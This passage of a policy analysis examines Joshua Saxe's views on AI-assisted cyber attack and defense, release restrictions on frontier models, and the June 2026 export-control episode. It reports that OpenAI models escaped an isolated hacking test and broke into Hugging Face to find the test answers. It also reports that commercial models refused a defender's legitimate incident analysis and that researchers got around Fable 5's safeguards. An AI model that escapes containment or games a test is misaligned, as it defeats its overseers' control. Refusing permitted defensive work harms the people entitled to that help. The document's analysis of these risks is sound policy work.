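His argument may still hold for investigating break-ins, because answers there are harder to check. A bug finder can often test its work by running an attack and seeing whether the program crashes. There's no such test for whether a strange login came from an intruder or from an employee on vacation.

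Other obstacles in the slides involve trust. An AI that attacks a company's own systems could find weak points before criminals do, but the company has to trust it a great deal, and Saxe said nobody knew how to solve that problem. The incident in which OpenAI's models escaped from training and broke into Hugging Face has probably made such trust harder to establish. Saxe had also found that security analysts preferred a detector they could understand to a more accurate one they couldn't.

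Saxe reported that simple rules, which look for known patterns in files or activity, usually beat machine learning at detecting attacks. This is consistent with his hopes for AI agents, because after a rule raises an alert, an agent can do the slower work of finding out what happened.

Saxe had also described the problem Glasswing later ran into. At some companies, he said, sorting through existing warnings about code was worth more than finding new bugs, because the tools already in use produced enough warnings.

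Another obstacle, Saxe argued in June 2025, is that writing secure code often depends on knowledge that an organization's engineers have never written down. A hospital's engineers may understand its confusing old data tables well enough to keep patient records private, while an AI that has only seen the code may not. At the time he also called AI's abilities a pale shadow of what teams of human programmers could do, citing the CyberGym benchmark, on which the best system reproduced only 11.9% of real bugs. That assessment is outdated, since a year later he called the models superhuman at finding bugs.

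More capable models still lack knowledge that nobody has written down. Garrity notes that maintainers know whether an attacker can reach a piece of code and whether the project meant to protect against a given attack. Lacking this knowledge may be one reason Claude rates flaws as more serious than maintainers do. Google has started asking its developers to write some of it down, in files that help models understand which parts of the code trust which others.

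### Staff and cost

A regional hospital network with two IT workers has nobody to write such files. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* is about weakly defended organizations like this one. Pre-release bug finding suits these organizations because the software maker does the work and they only have to install the update. AI monitoring takes more work on their part, because someone has to connect the agents to the network, decide what they may do and act on what they find.

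Saxe thinks the hard part now is building products that use powerful models to do defensive work reliably. These products could help small organizations most if they need little supervision. Saxe is in the business of building them, and he has not yet published evidence that they work without skilled staff.

Cost is another problem. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, warned that the rising cost of running the most capable models could favor attackers. Defenders have to protect every system they own, while an attacker can stop at the first way in. If it costs $1,000 to search one system thoroughly, a company with 5,000 systems pays $5 million for a single pass.

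Saxe points out that defenders as a group have far more chips than attackers, but Google doesn't use its chips to search a hospital's network for weaknesses. The cost argument is weakest for widely used software, where one search by the maker can protect millions of customers, and strongest for each organization's own network setup, which nobody else will pay to check.

### Do dual-use tools favor attackers?

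Saxe warned in March 2026 that defensive tools lagged behind the tools for finding vulnerabilities, and the Glasswing figures illustrate this gap. Claude has flagged about 60 possible flaws for every one that maintainers have fixed, and a criminal with the same list would need only a few that can be exploited.

This is compatible with his later statement that defenders have gained more so far, because attackers had mostly not yet exploited the lag. The course he described in March could still end badly if attackers start exploiting the lag before fixes speed up.

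In his essay on the Mythos ban, Saxe wrote that people had raised the same fears about earlier dual-use tools, such as Metasploit, a collection of ready-made exploits. Each time, he said, the argument that such tools benefit defenders won "because it was the correct one". This is harder to reconcile with his March argument, though both claims can be true if dual-use tools favor attackers only until defenders learn to act on what the tools find. Saxe doesn't mention the March argument in the essay or say how long that takes. Google can get a fix out in a day or two, while most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source maintainers still have no fix.

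## How Saxe differs from AI companies and governments on releasing models

Fixes for software vulnerabilities lag far behind their discovery, so AI developers have held back their strongest models to give defenders more time. The US government went further in June 2026 and forced a company to withdraw two of its strongest models. Saxe thinks that decisions like these rested on the wrong evidence and that faster release would have done more good than harm.

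### How a capability threshold works

A developer that uses a capability threshold decides in advance which abilities would make a model dangerous, tests each new model for them, and applies restrictions if it finds them. OpenAI sets its thresholds in the Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks. A model reaches the "High" level in cybersecurity if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale attacks. It could do that by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets, or the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in real attacks. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before it releases the model.

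Those safeguards can depend on who is using the model. Claw Times describes three levels of access to GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026. Ordinary users get the standard safeguards. Verified defenders get looser ones, so they can analyze malware or check that a fix works. Organizations that protect critical infrastructure can get GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version that also helps with authorized penetration tests.

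Anthropic was stricter with Mythos Preview in April 2026, when it decided on its own to limit the model to the defenders it had selected for Project Glasswing. Quinn recounts in *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* that the company suggested the model was too dangerous for public release.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) then tested the model and reported in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that it solved 73% of expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. AISI also built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, or about 20 hours of a person's work. Mythos Preview took over the whole network in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model. A later version tested by AISI succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and also took over a second network that the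 earlier version had failed to take over.

Nobody was defending these networks, though, and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore couldn't say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. That makes its results hard to apply to a threshold like OpenAI's, which refers to reasonably well-protected targets. AISI advised organizations to install updates, control access and keep good logs.

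### What the US government did

On June 2, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray, describes a voluntary system in which the NSA runs classified benchmarks and the government can examine a model before release. The government gets up to 30 days with a model before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft of the order allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

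Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to two newer models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the ban covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone.

Anthropic said the government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, which were meant to limit the model's use for tasks such as finding vulnerabilities. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* adds that Anthropic considered the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position.

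The ban was still in force on June 22, when the heads of the Five Eyes cybersecurity agencies issued a joint warning. The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that frontier models will transform both attack and defense within months. It urges organizations to disconnect systems that don't need to be online, install fixes faster, deal with unsupported software and use AI for defense. It doesn't call for limits on models, although two American officials signed it.

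OpenAI released GPT-5.6 four days later, but only to a small group of partners at first, as the government had requested. OpenAI had expected to stagger the release, but not under limits as severe as government approval of each customer and only about 20 partners at launch, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). In *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol*, OpenAI objected to making this a "long-term default", partly because it keeps the best tools from people who defend computer systems.

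The Commerce Department lifted its ban on June 30. MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) reported the next day that Anthropic would bring Fable 5 back gradually and that the government had cleared Mythos 5 for US organizations.

The law and policy journal Just Security points out that the June order disclaims mandatory licensing, which would have required existing legal authority or a new act of Congress. Critics think the government introduced licensing anyway. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) cites the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as proof. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* adds that the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework in August but declined to publish it. If the framework is secret and the benchmarks are classified,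 outsiders can't check which test results lead to which restrictions.

### Saxe's objection

Saxe told ChinaTalk that the government had kept Mythos and GPT-5.6 from launching because their ability to find bugs exceeded a capability threshold. He mixes up several decisions. Anthropic itself limited Mythos Preview in April. The government's June ban applied to two later models and came after Fable 5 was public, and Anthropic reported that the reason was a weakness in the safeguards. GPT-5.6 fits his description best, though OpenAI says the government requested that limit.

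Saxe thinks the government should have looked at how attackers and defenders actually use AI that finds vulnerabilities, and at how vulnerable critical infrastructure is. In his view, it would have seen that defenders were benefiting from these tools while attackers mostly did without them, so releasing the models faster would have been "a net positive".

Saxe had already criticized the focus on models in May, in an essay titled *Against technocentrism in AI safety*. He wrote that much of AI safety treats the model itself as the central object of analysis and the central source of risk. Capability thresholds do this, because a model gets the same score whether its users will mostly be criminals or software makers, and whether their targets are banks or small hospitals.

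But evidence of real use is also incomplete, because nobody outside the developer has yet used an unreleased model. Saxe has to infer what attackers would do with a new model from what they did with weaker ones. Attackers may have left undiscovered flaws alone partly because they had no tool good enough to find them. Some of the defenders' success also came from Project Glasswing, where they had Mythos Preview and the public didn't. That shows that defenders benefit from access, but not what would happen if attackers had it too.

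### The case for waiting

Saxe's own view that criminals adopt AI slowly is a reason for caution. If he's right, their low use of AI today is weak evidence of how they will use a model a year after its release. Defenders may be even slower. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* predicts that weakly defended organizations will spend more on security, but probably late.

A rare disaster can also outweigh a steady benefit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a model for a month costs defenders $50 million in attacks the model would have helped them stop. Releasing it immediately carries a 5% chance that criminals use it in a mass attack that does $2 billion in damage, which the delay would have prevented. The average harm from immediate release is $100 million, so waiting is better, even though 19 times out of 20 there would have been no such attack. If the chance is only 1%, the average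 harm is $20 million and immediate release is better.

It is hard to tell from a record with no mass attacks whether the risk per release is 5% or 1%. Ten releases in a row would pass without a mass attack about 60% of the time at a 5% risk, and about 90% of the time at a 1% risk.

Another argument for waiting is that release is hard to reverse. This is only partly true of models that run on the developer's own computers. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 as soon as the ban arrived. Any exploits already built with them would still have worked, but nobody could use the models to build more. The argument is much stronger for open-weight models, because a developer can't switch off copies that people have downloaded.

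Waiting also gives defenders a head start, if they use it. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* cites an AISI finding that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model released in June, trailed frontier models by four to seven months. Google can easily fix a bug in Chrome in that time, but Anthropic's November count of Glasswing fixes suggests that many open-source maintainers need longer. Aspen Digital also reports that the median time to fully resolve a vulnerability known to be under attack has risen from 32 days to 43.

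Aspen Digital concludes that the government should put more effort into helping defenders and less into restricting models. It wants the government to give operators of critical infrastructure AI tools, training, and help checking what the tools find. It notes that defenders have more people and computing power than attackers, but warns that neither helps unless someone knows how to use the tools. On this view, faster release would do little for a hospital with two IT workers.

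### When a model refuses to help a defender

Some restrictions hinder defenders after a model is released. While investigating the July 2026 intrusion, Hugging Face's staff wanted to use AI to analyze a record of more than 17,000 actions by the intruder. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that the analysis required submitting real attack commands to commercial models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because they couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which had "refused a large part of that work".

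The staff switched to GLM-5.2, which they could run on their own computers, and finished in hours work that usually takes days. Hugging Face advised other defenders to have such a model ready before an attack. It also wrote that its experience was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models.

Even talk about hacking can trigger these safeguards. While ChinaTalk was preparing the transcript of Saxe's interview, Claude flagged the text as related to cybersecurity and so moved the job from Fable to an older model.

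Hugging Face needed a way to prove it was a defender. Faster release wouldn't have helped, since the models it tried first were already available. OpenAI has since added the company to its trusted access program, which gives vetted defenders fuller use of its models. But an organization that applies only after a break-in may lose time it can't spare, and a small one may not have the computers or staff to run a large open-weight model itself.

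### Where Saxe agrees with the cautious side

Saxe said the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face were in training, but OpenAI (2026) says it was testing their hacking ability in an isolated environment with some of their safeguards turned off. The models got out of that environment and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers to the test.

One of the models involved in the incident was a research prototype that OpenAI never intended to release, so a rule that applies only when a company releases a model would not have prevented it. The incident happened during the kind of test that thresholds depend on. Saxe said that Anthropic, Meta, the testing company Irregular and AISI had all had similar incidents in the previous year or so.

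He blamed poor security at the labs. People there work under great pressure to release models quickly, and he compared their security for training runs to the culture of a graduate students' computer lab. He thought two well-known precautions, better isolation and a team watching the models, would have stopped these incidents. He expects precautions to get harder as companies train more capable models on longer and more realistic tasks.

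Saxe thinks the market will fix part of this, because nobody wants to buy a coding agent that hacks another company once in a thousand uses. He thinks "we probably need some kind of regulation" for the safety measures that companies have no commercial reason to adopt. He'd welcome a pause in AI development if every American and Chinese lab joined, but he doesn't expect that to happen.

This puts him closer to Anthropic than his criticism of the June restrictions might suggest. In a statement quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law and based on technical facts. Saxe hasn't said what his regulation would require, but his complaint about the labs suggests rules for how they train and test models, whether or not they release them.

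He also told ChinaTalk that the labs already have much of the research they need and have been slow to use it. ChinaTalk published a reply written by Claude Fable, which agreed about isolation and similar controls but disagreed about making models want to behave well. It argued that researchers can show that models sometimes deceive people but don't yet know how to prevent this reliably.

### An observatory for AI cyber risk

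Saxe wants a new organization to collect the evidence he thinks is needed for release decisions. It would track how attackers and defenders use AI, forecast how the risks will change and advise policymakers. As far as he knows, no agency in the United States or a friendly country does this now. He says donors are willing to pay, and ChinaTalk advertised an eight-figure budget. The difficulty is finding a leader who knows AI, cybersecurity and statistical forecasting and can explain the results to policymakers.

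While at Meta, Saxe asked in the abstract of his talk on AI cybersecurity safety how to build a good "observe, orient, decide, act loop" when the stakes are high and much is uncertain. The phrase comes from military strategy and describes continually adjusting to a changing situation. He later told ChinaTalk that the observatory would provide the data for such a loop, much as maps of infections did during the COVID pandemic.

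The *Frontier AI Cybersecurity Observatory*, a similarly named project, collects benchmark results to track what AI models can do. Saxe's observatory would have to estimate what criminals do in secret, which is harder. Suppose investigators find signs of AI in 10 of 100 break-ins. If they recognize AI half the time, the true number is about 20. If they know only that they recognize it between 25% and 80% of the time, the true number could be from about 13 to 40. Better detection would narrow that range, but the observatory would still have no data on how criminals use a model before its release. Policymakers would need capability tests to assess a model at that stage, and CNAS recommended in 2025 that the government strengthen them.

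Saxe had written on Twitter that institutions could deal with superintelligence and misaligned AI if these emerged as major risks. In its closing note, ChinaTalk objected that some dangers develop too fast for this approach, and compared it to planning to put out the fire after a nuclear test has ignited the atmosphere. If AI systems with harmful goals start building better versions of themselves, there may be no time to write policy after the first warning.

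The objection is weaker for cybercrime, where harm usually comes from many separate attacks and early ones can serve as a warning. How fast governments respond still matters. In the year a government might need to act on a warning, attackers' use of AI would grow by about 40% if it doubled every two years, but sixteenfold if it doubled every three months.
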